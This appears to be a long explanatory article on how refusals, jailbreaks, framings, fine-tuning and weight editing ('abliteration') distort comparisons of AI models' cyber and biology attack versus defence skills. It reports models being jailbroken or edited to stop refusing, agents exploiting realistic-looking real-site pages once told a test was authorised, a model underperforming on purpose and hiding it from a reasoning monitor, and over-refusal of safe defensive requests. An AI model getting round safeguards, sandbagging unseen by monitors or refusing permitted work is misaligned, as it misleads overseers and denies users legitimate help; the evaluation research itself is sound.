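| Model | Accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
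| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe online as long as nobody steals its weights. Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, all four might be safe to release, and GPT-4o's compliance becomes a problem for its successors. Bowen and colleagues chose both limits for illustration, and they caution that the test does not definitively assess any of these models.

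Few developers published results for both a version with safeguards and a low-refusal version of the same model in early 2025. According to one survey, OpenAI did so for o1. Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and Anthropic's reports covered only a low-refusal version. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) mostly tested the models that customers could use.

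One objection is that a developer can argue for safety by showing either that the model has no dangerous ability or that it refuses reliably, and doesn't need to show both. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers also need to plan for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. The objection is even weaker when the aim is to explain a gap between attack and defence scores, because neither version's attack score alone shows how much of the gap comes from refusals.

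A more practical worry is that a helpful-only model is itself dangerous, and a developer that makes one for testing creates something new for thieves to steal. Bowen and colleagues answer that strict security can manage this risk. That seems a fair answer for a developer that already guards its weights well, but a weaker one for others.

Their scheme does not measure defence, since both of its tests concern dangerous requests. Those tests are enough for judging a release, but explaining a gap between attack and defence skills also requires defence scores for both versions of the model, as in the two-by-two comparison.

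### Multiple-choice questions as a cheap substitute

Bowen and colleagues had no helpful-only versions of the four models, because companies keep them private. They used multiple-choice questions instead, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison will usually still choose between four answers to a question about the underlying chemistry. The researchers treat a model's accuracy on these questions as a lower bound on what it could do without safeguards.

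Reflection used a stricter version of the same idea on 408 chemistry questions. It gave Beam each question with four options, labelled A to D, and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Beam wrote nothing, so it couldn't refuse. It scored 62.4%, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which is easy with open weights. It also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, so Beam's score isn't comparable with that of a reasoning model such as o1.

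Multiple-choice scores are a weaker measure of ability than they seem. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. A model that knew 27% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 45%, as Gemini did, and one that knew about 63% would be expected to score 72%. Recognising a correct answer is also easier than producing one.

The substitution works even less well for cybersecurity. A multiple-choice question about the flaw in the dental clinics' service could ask which of four scripts deletes another clinic's appointments. A model might pick the right script without being able to write it, or to repair it when the first attempt fails. A matching defence question could ask which of four changes fixes the flaw. Models would rarely refuse either question, but the gap between the two scores would compare how well a model recognises attacks and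 fixes rather than how well it can attack or defend a system.

### What happened when Llama 3 stopped refusing

Bowen and colleagues also made their own helpful-only models from five versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. They trained each one on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers, then repeated the chemistry tests. Each cell gives the result before and after this training:

| Llama version | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals of open requests | Accuracy on open requests |
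|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 15% → 5% |
| 3.2, 3B | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 18% → 8% |
| 3.1, 8B | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 18% → 15% |
| 3.1, 70B | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 15% → 15% |
| 3.3, 70B | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 15% → 23% |

The training removed most refusals and hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which the model picks the most likely ending to a passage, fell by at most two points. This suggests that removing refusals need not damage general skill. The two smallest models provide little evidence about chemistry, however, because they scored close to chance both before and after the training.

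If refusals had been hiding knowledge, accuracy on the open requests should have risen once the models stopped refusing, but it rose for only one of the five. The 8B model refused 80% of the requests before retraining and got 18% right, which implies that it answered 90% of the accepted ones correctly. After retraining, it answered only 16% of the accepted ones correctly. It may originally have refused nearly everything it didn't know, but faulty grading seems more likely. Another model's accuracy before retraining was higher than the share of requests it accepted. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies and trust the multiple-choice scores more.

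Attack and defence benchmarks still need a reliable checker when they use a helpful-only model. If the attack score stays flat after refusals disappear, the model may lack the skill, or the grader may have confused refusals with answers. The sample was also small, so the one improvement, from 15% to 23%, was three more correct answers out of 39.

Refusal rates on one set of requests didn't predict those on another either. After retraining, Llama 3.3 70B refused 5% of AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests, but 21% of the chemistry requests. An evaluator who had checked only AdvBench would have underestimated the remaining refusals, so evaluators need to measure the refusal rate on the benchmark's own attack tasks.

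### Scoring refusals as successes

Developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a system card, a report published at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests on several versions of the model. For four biology tests, which estimate how much the model could help a novice, OpenAI used a version that refuses. It published one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. The column for dropped refusals in this table follows from those two scores, provided that none of the refused answers had earned credit:

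| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals dropped | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Counting every refusal as a failure gives a lower bound on Astra's ability, and counting every refusal as a success gives an upper bound. On three of the tests, both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold, so refusals can't affect the conclusion. They matter only for tacit knowledge, where Astra could be well below the threshold or well above it, so a helpful-only model would be most useful there. The same method works for comparing attack and defence scores. If one side leads whether refusals count as failures or as successes,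 the evaluator already knows which ability is greater.

When refusals count as successes, a model can raise its score by refusing more. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than to greater ability. A reader who compared only the adjusted scores of two model generations could mistake a more cautious model for a more knowledgeable one.

Evaluation reports also need to state every time how they counted refusals. OpenAI reports a single score of 79.2% on the tacit-knowledge test for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, and its table doesn't show how refusals were counted. If they counted as failures, one refused question out of 60 could have kept the score below the 80% threshold. OpenAI applies its stricter biology safeguards to GPT-6 Sol anyway, so no decision depended on the score.

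For the same system card, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra with the provider filters off and dropped the questions that the model refused. Because this method differs from OpenAI's, Astra's score of 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test isn't directly comparable with either of OpenAI's scores.

### The helpful-only tests of Astra

OpenAI used a helpful-only version for harder biology tests, meant to detect whether Astra could help experts create new threats. OpenAI had trained the ordinary model to refuse many requests of this kind. Four tests have scores for both versions:

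| Test | Threshold | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Which of five proteins binds to a target (higher is better) | 30% | 0% | 0% |

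The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests, slightly worse on one and the same on the fourth. If refusals had been lowering the ordinary model's scores, the differences should have been larger and all in the same direction. Most of these tasks ask for numerical predictions from laboratory data, which may not look dangerous enough to refuse. But the retraining could have reduced the model's general skill, cancelling out a gain from fewer refusals.

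Astra scored zero on the binding test, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Stricter refusal training is unlikely to explain the lower score, because the helpful-only version of Astra also scored zero.

OpenAI's final tables use whichever of the two scores is closer to the threshold. This is a sensible precaution when testing whether a model might be dangerous. But if evaluators did it only for attack, it would bias a comparison with defence, because the better of two noisy scores is too high on average.

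None of the biology tests with helpful-only scores measures defence. SecureBio also gave the helpful-only version agentic tasks, including one in which the model tries to disguise DNA sequences so that they pass a supplier's safety screening. It scored 0.728 on that task, against 0.726 for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If SecureBio also tested how well the same version detects disguised sequences, it could say whether the model is better at evading the screening or at improving it.

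### Which version took the cyber tests?

OpenAI's system card mentions no helpful-only model in its account of Astra's cyber tests. The results on OpenAI's launch page came from Daybreak Blue, the tier for approved defenders, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 without its extra safeguards. Both setups leave at least some trained refusals in place.

OpenAI does report attack and defence tasks for the same version of Astra. With Daybreak Blue, the model completed 100% of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. OpenAI reports that this was an increase over the default version, so the usual safeguards had been preventing some defensive work. The gap with Daybreak Blue varies enormously with the attack task:

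| Attack task | Completed with Daybreak Blue | Defence minus attack |
|---|---|---|
| PoC exploits | 92% | 8 points |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 76.9% | 23.1 points |
| Advanced cyber requests | 3.5% | 96.5 points |

The default version of Astra completed 2.4% of the PoC tasks and 7.4% of the simulated attacks, so the restrictions accounted for most of the gap on PoCs and a large part of the gap on simulated attacks. Refusals probably also explain the 96.5-point gap on advanced requests, since retraining raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on such requests from 2.0% to 95.0%.

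These figures don't establish that Astra is better at defence. OpenAI designed the tasks to check whether safeguards hinder useful work, not to match attack and defence for difficulty. Also, a helpful-only version couldn't score higher than 100% on defence, so we can't tell from that score how much harder the defence tasks could have been.

OpenAI came close to a better comparison in another test. Experts gave Astra a web browser and an operating-system kernel, and it found previously unknown flaws and wrote working exploits for both targets. The experts then asked it to write patches, so the same model did both attack and defence work on the same flaws. OpenAI doesn't report how good the patches were. There were too few targets for reliable percentages, but checking the patches would still have given some evidence about defence.

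Outside testers also concentrated on attack. Irregular gave Astra three sets of offensive tasks. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the largest set, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results show that Astra is a much better attacker than its predecessor, but they don't show whether its defensive skill grew as much, because the tests included no defence tasks.

### What a compliant model may still lack

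A model can comply with every attack request and still fail because its developer removed the relevant knowledge from the training data. For example, a model that has never read an exploit might spot the missing check in the clinic service and add it, but struggle to write the attack script. A helpful-only version would try to write the script and fail. That failure belongs in a measure of ability because it is a limit of the model. But it doesn't show that exploits are inherently harder for AI than patches, because the developer taught the model only how to patch.

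Beam may be such a case. Reflection reports that it excluded exploit collections, malware source code and practical attack guidance from Beam's training data. In the same report, however, it describes pretraining filters only for duplicates, adult content and personal data, and leaves filters for particular harms to future models. The exclusion may therefore have applied only to later training, in which case Beam could still have learned about exploits in pretraining.

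Even if the exclusion weakened Beam at attack, the model was still fairly skilled. Reflection tested it on 50 hacking challenges from Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. On the 14 hard challenges, it had the second-highest score of the models tested.

Beam failed five easy challenges, which is surprising because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. A model that does well on hard tasks shouldn't fail easy ones for lack of skill. Refusals could explain the failures. In Reflection's conversation tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models compared. But Reflection doesn't report how many hacking challenges Beam refused, and gaps in the training data or trouble with the scaffold could also have caused the failures. Reading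 the transcripts of the five failures would probably show the cause.

Reflection did count refusals in one of its biology knowledge tests. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions. Excluding those raised its accuracy only slightly, from 37.9% to 39.8%, but moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 models. Beam refused much more often when asked directly for help, declining 64.6% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test.

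A developer could measure how much filtering matters by training two otherwise identical models, one with the excluded material and one without, and giving both the same attack and defence tasks. The comparison would also show whether the filter weakens defence, which seems possible because defenders learn from exploits too. This experiment is expensive for a large model.

A model that no longer refuses can still underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. Reasoning that shows no sign of underperformance is therefore weak evidence that a helpful-only version of Astra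 is trying its best, though the test doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

Memorised answers are a separate problem, and they push the attack score up. OpenAI suspects that they inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. On one task, the model couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published one and used that. On a set OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, the model's best success rate was 31.5%. The two scores use different scoring rules, so the 68.5-point difference isn't all due to memory. Still, an evaluator who used the older flaws for attack and new ones for defence could make Astra look much better at attack than it is.

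### Who can run these tests?

Most outside researchers can't get a helpful-only version of a closed model. SecureBio received one for Astra, along with an ordinary checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. With those four versions and a set of defence tasks, it could have run the full two-by-two comparison.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the law should give government safety bodies access to models without safeguards, under strict security. They point to Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models through programming interfaces and other technical means, including access to source code. They also cite the now superseded second draft of the EU's code of practice, under which developers would have compared a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". That passage covered only what developers report and gave independent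 evaluators no right to run the tests.

Security professionals can instead apply for trusted access. OpenAI verifies the identity of individuals and the eligibility of organisations, and individuals must turn on extra account security. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to give the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first, followed by Daybreak Blue. A similar programme serves biology researchers. Neither programme removes monitoring or allows the most dangerous kinds of request, so an approved evaluator gets a model with fewer refusals rather than a helpful-only one, though this may be enough for PoCs.

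For evaluators without approval, the refusal rate could also rise partway through a benchmark. OpenAI can move an account to stricter settings if it shows signs of misuse, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale, and running an attack benchmark looks much like that. Someone who ran all the attack tasks before the defence tasks could then get extra refusals on the defence tasks. Mixing the two kinds of task and recording their order would make such a change easier to detect.

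Access also includes information about what went wrong in a run. The four private companies that tried to jailbreak Astra could see which stage of the safeguards was responsible for each block. Evaluators with the same feedback could count filter blocks and the model's own refusals separately. The UK AI Security Institute had less information when it studied whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It ran out of time to test the model as an agent, and up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Without those summaries, it is harder to distinguish a model that couldn't finish an attack from one that refused without saying so.

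## Can prompts or jailbreaks make the two sides comparable?

An evaluator who doesn't have access to a helpful-only model can try to get the deployed model to attempt the attack tasks. The simplest way is to add truthful context, such as a statement that the task is an authorised test on an isolated copy of the software. Another is to use a jailbreak, which is an input designed to defeat refusals, whether or not its claims are true. Both are wrappers, meaning extra text placed around the task. Wrappers sometimes reduce refusals, but their effect varies between models, and a jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task.

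A model may be unable to tell truthful context from a jailbreak. A false claim of authorisation can use the same words as a true one, and *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* points out that agents can't reliably check either. The difference still matters to the evaluator, because truthful context leaves the task unchanged and resembles what an honest customer would write, while a jailbreak may change how the model reads the question or reasons about it.

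### One set of tasks, four introductions

Saebo and colleagues gave five models the same 50 tasks with four introductions, which they call framings. The user presented the work as a university assignment, a job for the software's own security team, a penetration test for a client, or a benchmark of AI models. Only the last was true. The researchers call the framings realistic context in one place and jailbreaks in another, which shows that the two can be hard to tell apart.

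GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed. The other two models moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Measure | No framing | Range across the four framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safe requests accepted | 53.4% | 37.0–50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Risky requests refused | 54.5% | 20.8–50.6% |

The 50 tasks contain 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones. Opus 5.5 accepted 39 of the safe requests without a framing and 27 when the user claimed to be a student. Terra refused 42 of the risky requests without a framing and as few as 16 with one, apparently the same student framing. The same framing can therefore make one model comply less and another comply more.

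Changing the framing could narrow the gap between defence and attack scores for both models, but for different reasons. Terra attempted more of the attack tasks, so its attack score could rise. Opus 5.5 refused every risky request under every framing, so its attack score stayed at zero and the gap could narrow only if its defence score fell. An evaluator who looked only at the gap might think that the framing had worked on both models.

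Each result comes from a single run. Terra's drop of 26 refusals is much too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 accepted 12 fewer requests, but that drop is only about two standard errors and is the largest of four, so it is weaker evidence. The smallest changes in the table are two or three requests. The framings also differed in more than their stated purpose. Three stressed the submission format, and the benchmark framing asked the model not to underperform.

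### Calling the task a test of ability

Telling a model that it is taking a capability test has the advantage of honesty. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, provide some evidence on how a model's belief that it is being tested affects refusals. They took 52 harmful requests, each with a chain of reasoning in which the open-weight model Qwen3-32B had not mentioned being tested. They then inserted a sentence about a test into that reasoning and let the model continue 50 times.

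| Sentence inserted into the reasoning | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user may be testing an ability (five versions) | 48.8–61.6% |
| The user may be testing the model (no purpose given) | 58.7% |
| The user may be testing its safety or limits (six versions) | 60.4–70.7% |

Four of the five sentences about ability led to fewer refusals than the general sentence. The exception, which asked whether the model could generate "such content", led to slightly more. One passage in the paper reverses these effects, but the paper's refusal rates and discussion agree with the table.

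Mentioning an ability test may still lead to more refusals than not mentioning a test. The model refused 42.3% of the requests in the original runs, a lower rate than after any inserted sentence. This comparison is rough because the researchers had chosen runs with no mention of testing, and such runs tend to contain fewer refusals anyway.

The experiment also changed the model's own reasoning, and a statement from a user might have a different effect. The requests were openly harmful, unlike most benchmark tasks, and came from a set that made the model especially likely to mention testing. A second open-weight model, OLMo-3-32B, showed similar trends. Opus 5.5, at least, accepted fewer safe requests with any of the four framings, including the benchmark one, than with none.

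### Permission, addresses and earlier conversation

Statements of permission have worked well in some studies. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 runs by four mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini, when the prompt described authorised penetration testing. The scaffold could repeat the authorisation once near the start, so a model may have refused at first and then agreed. In BountyBench, o3 rarely refused in the scaffold whose prompt described a bug-bounty search. But the models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused more often when students said they had permission.

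Tests with the web-agent framework show that refusals can depend heavily on how a target is presented. The tests used simple web pages built with known flaws and run on a local test machine. Most agents exploited the flaws well when they saw the true local address, but several models refused nearly everything when the same pages appeared under a real website's address.

The researchers then made the pages look like part of real websites in government, healthcare, power and transport, where they think agents should always refuse. Refusals fell for nearly every model:

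| Model | Refusals, simple pages under a real address | Refusals, realistic pages under a real address |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |

The researchers credit the low refusal rates largely to prompts that described the scope and rules of a security test. When the agents were asked afterwards why they had complied, authorisation and scope were among the most common reasons. The pages also differed between the two conditions, so the prompt wording may not explain the whole change.

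After a first look at a realistic page, the agents were also more likely to identify it as belonging to a real website under the real address (25–98% of the time) than under a local one (0–15%). But recognising a real website didn't reliably lead to refusal. In a harder test, which asked only for a plan, GPT-5.1 Codex recognised the live site 98% of the time and never refused.

The success rate on the simple pages with their true, local address is the useful measure of ability. The framework multiplies this rate by the share of requests accepted under a real address to get a "utility" score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores zero, although Sonnet could exploit the pages when it saw the local address. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do should report the success rate separately and make sure that a harmless test target looks harmless.

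Earlier conversation can also change how a model responds to the same request. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), researchers put 20 security requests to eight models after an invented exchange. The models complied in 67 of 160 cases when the assistant in that exchange had refused earlier requests, in 108 when it had accepted unrelated ones, and in 123 when it had accepted related ones. Even after the invented refusals, the models accepted 397 of 400 clearly harmless requests.

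One early refusal could therefore lower the attack score for the rest of a conversation without affecting the easiest defence tasks. Saebo and colleagues avoided this in their main test by starting every task in a new conversation.

### What a jailbreak can cost

Even if a jailbreak removes every refusal, the answers may be worse than the model could otherwise give. This is hard to measure on harmful tasks, because nobody knows how well the model would have done without its refusals. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, solved the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

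They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse biology or maths questions, and checked on other subjects that this had not reduced the models' general ability. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with those of the original model. They call the relative loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax":

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

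The largest loss of accuracy in maths was 92%, which would take a model that normally solved 94 out of 100 school problems down to about 8. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, including an instruction that cancelled the order to refuse, so the model still had the ability and particular jailbreaks caused the loss. A jailbreak's success at getting answers didn't predict how accurate those answers would be, so an evaluator can't treat compliance as proof that a jailbreak has left accuracy intact.

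Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals. They reworded maths problems to mention dangerous subjects, without changing the calculations, and Haiku refused most of them. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention harmless but equally odd things, such as unicorns. After a jailbreak, Haiku's accuracy on the dangerous versions was up to 26% lower than on the control problems. The researchers kept only the dangerous versions of problems that Haiku had solved in harmless form. Haiku may have solved some of those by luck, which could exaggerate the loss.

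The tax also covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so it has the same bias as success given compliance. It will look too low if a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions.

### Do stronger models lose less?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the measurement at Anthropic with newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology and science questions. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and the average accuracy with one, for the weakest and strongest models tested:

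| Question set | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (hazard-related knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

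Haiku lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from using a larger Llama model. The two studies used different models and jailbreaks, and many of the later study's jailbreaks made the question harder to read, which stronger models handled better. An evaluator therefore can't safely apply a correction measured on one model or jailbreak to another.

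The average for Opus also hides a loss of about a quarter on the cloning questions. Zhu and colleagues found that performance generally fell more on tasks that need more reasoning, though they call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

Exploits need long reasoning and repeated use of tools, so the most relevant result may be a preliminary test of agents doing biology research. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, with losses from under 2% to over 75%. Each condition had only 30 tasks, and Zhu and colleagues warn that adapting the jailbreaks to agents differently might preserve more ability.

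A loss of that size could replace the error from refusals with an equally large one. For the invented model from earlier, refusals lowered the attack score from 60 to 36. If a jailbreak removed all the refusals but reduced the model's ability by 40%, the attack score would still be 36, and comparing it with a plain defence score of 60 would still give a false gap of 24 points. As with safe completions, the error would not show up in the worst-case bounds, because the refusal rate would be zero.

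The error can also distort measurements of progress over time. From Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by 28 points without jailbreaks and by 48 points with them. If evaluators jailbroke each model for the attack tasks but used plain prompts for defence, attack skills could appear to improve much faster than they had.

### The same wrapper on both sides

A fairer design uses the same wrapper for attack and defence, and adds a harmless control task to measure what the wrapper costs. The evaluator runs all three kinds of task with and without the wrapper. In this invented example, the wrapper removes every refusal:

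| | Attack | Defence | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 36 | 60 | 80 |
| With the wrapper | 45 | 45 | 60 |

Defence leads by 24 points in the plain scores. Using the wrapper only for attack reduces the lead to 15 points, which is still wrong. With the wrapper on both sides, the gap is zero.

The control score falls from 80 to 60, so the wrapper reduces the model's ability by a quarter. Dividing the wrapped attack and defence scores by 0.75 gives 60 for each, which is the true ability in this example. The plain defence score was already 60, so there is no sign that refusals had lowered it. If the defence score had fallen by less than a quarter, the wrapper might have removed some refusals on defence tasks too.

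This correction works only if a wrapper lowers performance on the control as much as on the tasks it stands for. A multiple-choice quiz would probably underestimate the loss for an agent writing an exploit. For the dental clinics' service, a better control would be writing a script that logs in and moves one of the user's own appointments. The agent would have to read similar code, write a script and test it, but would have nothing to refuse. Patching might need its own control, because the wrapper could affect repairs and exploits differently.

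The control shouldn't be so easy that the model scores near 100% whatever the wrapper does. The correction also adds noise. If each score in the example comes from 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the attack score rises from about 5 points to about 9.

Evaluators should choose the wrappers before seeing the results, or apply the same selection rule everywhere. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, both with and without a jailbreak. Keeping the best of ten for attack but using a single prompt for defence would favour attack even if the wording made no difference.

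*Beyond Refusal* (2026) shows how a study of truthful wrappers can separate the effect of claiming permission from that of sounding like a security specialist. It kept the code, task, answer format and scoring fixed, and varied only whether the prompt mentioned authorisation and which of four levels of security vocabulary it used. Its two tasks, finding the faulty line and naming the type of flaw, are both defensive, so a study of paired scores would have to add matching exploit tasks.

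### When a filter stops the run

None of these designs can measure ability on a task that a provider's filter stops before the model starts work. Filters caused nearly all of the closed models' refusals in CyberDualEval, and no framing got Opus 5.5 to attempt any risky request.

Context can sometimes change what a filter blocks. When Terra was given no framing, nearly all its refusals came from the filter, so the filter must have blocked less often under the student framing, where the refusal rate was much lower. Either the stated purpose made the filter less likely to block, or the model worked in a way that triggered the filter less often. For Opus 5.5, the extra mentions of security may have made the filter more likely to block.

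*Same Request, Different Boundary* found that models also differ in how they withhold help. Provider blocks stood out for one model, Sol, and limited answers for another, Luna. An evaluator who combines these in one refusal rate can't tell whether a wrapper changed the model's behaviour or the filter's. The wrapper may also cause new blocks on the defence and control tasks, so evaluators need to count filter blocks separately for attack, defence and control tasks.

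Jailbreaks have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of ability separately from whether a jailbreak got past the filters, and most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past current filters. The strongest got 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's filter and lowered accuracy on the question sets by less than 5%. It lowered performance much more in the agent test, apparently because it interfered with the task's instructions.

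Wrappers are of little use for the open-weight models in CyberDualEval, which almost never refused. They are more useful for a model like Terra, which attempts some attack tasks and refuses others.

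## Can fine-tuning or weight editing give a fair comparison?

Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model itself instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Weight editing changes the weights directly, usually to suppress the internal signal that goes with refusing, an edit known as "abliteration". Hobbyists and companies publish many such less-restricted derivatives of open-weight models. These derivatives give outside researchers something close to a helpful-only model, but they make a fair test only if the alteration removed refusals and did little else.

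### Three effects of altering a model

Altering a model can remove its refusals, damage its general skill or teach it the attack task. Several of these can happen at once, and each changes the scores in its own way:

| Effect | Attack score | Defence score | Ordinary coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals disappear | Rises | Rises if the model refused defence tasks | Stays the same |
| General skill suffers | Falls | Falls | Falls |
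| The model learns the attack task | Rises | May rise a little | Hardly changes |

Fine-tuning or weight editing gives a fair comparison only if it removes refusals without changing the model's skills. Using ordinary coding as a control task would reveal general damage, but it can't distinguish lost refusals from new attack skills, because both raise the attack score and leave the coding score unchanged.

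The original model's record of refusals helps with that. In the earlier invented example, the model refused 40 of 100 attack tasks and solved 36 of the other 60. Suppose an altered version scores 60. If it solves the same 36 and 24 of those it used to refuse, lost refusals explain the whole rise. If it now solves 50 of the 60 tasks that the original attempted, it has probably learned something, because the original never refused those. (It may also have been holding back without saying so.)

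The type of training doesn't determine whether a model learns new behaviour or only shows what it could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on examples can bring out behaviour the model could already produce or teach it behaviour it could not. The same is true of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and is rewarded for good results. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between these two effects and calls it essential for evaluating capability.

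### A nearly clean case

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, come close to isolating the effect of refusals. They wanted to know whether models could produce training examples for flaw detectors, so they asked three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to add an SQL injection flaw to safe Python programs. Such a flaw lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The researchers then edited the models' weights to remove refusals and repeated the requests.

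| Model size | Refusals before the edit | Flaw added after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 73% on one set of programs, 5% on the other | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

The edit almost eliminated refusals at every size. Once edited, the largest model was very good at the task. The smallest had attempted the task even before the edit, but usually failed. An evaluator testing the unedited models would have given the largest a score of zero and might have concluded that the smallest was more dangerous.

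The models seem to have kept their general skill, since more than 93% of the programs were still valid Python. Carleo and colleagues also rejected any edited model that did badly on harmless prompts, because a low success rate might otherwise just mean that the edit had broken the model.

Valid Python is an easy standard to meet, however, and the prompt explained what change to make, so the task was much easier than writing an exploit. The study also did not test defence. Asking the same models to repair flawed versions of the same programs would have made it a paired comparison.

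### Side effects

Other edits have done more damage. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports results for four models on three reasoning benchmarks before and after an edit that removed refusals. Scores fell in all but two cases, typically by 5–30% of their original value. By contrast, Bowen and colleagues' retraining of Llama 3 hardly changed its multiple-choice scores, so the damage appears to depend on the model, the method and the test.

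If an edit reduces the invented model's skill by 15%, its true attack and defence abilities both fall from 60 to 51. An evaluator who compares the edited model's attack score with the original's defence score would report a false 9-point advantage for defence. The two-by-two comparison avoids this error by testing the edited version on both attack and defence.

An edit can also change a model's behaviour without making it noticeably less competent. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two open-weight models and their edited versions predict whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall each week. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove, but the edited Gemma model still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Gemma became slightly less confident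 in its predictions and Qwen more confident. Both still followed the instructions well, though Gemma became slightly worse at it.

Fafuła tested no security tasks, but a similar shift could affect an agent that has to judge whether its exploit or patch is finished. An optimistic agent might stop too early. Because the confidence changes went in opposite directions, an evaluator can't measure the side effects on one model and assume they apply to another.

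The files that come with a derivative can also distort the comparison. The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that sets how software formats messages for the model, and the template garbled the instructions. Fafuła noticed the problem, discarded the results and repeated the run with the original model's template. Without that check, he could have attributed the effects of the formatting error to the edit.

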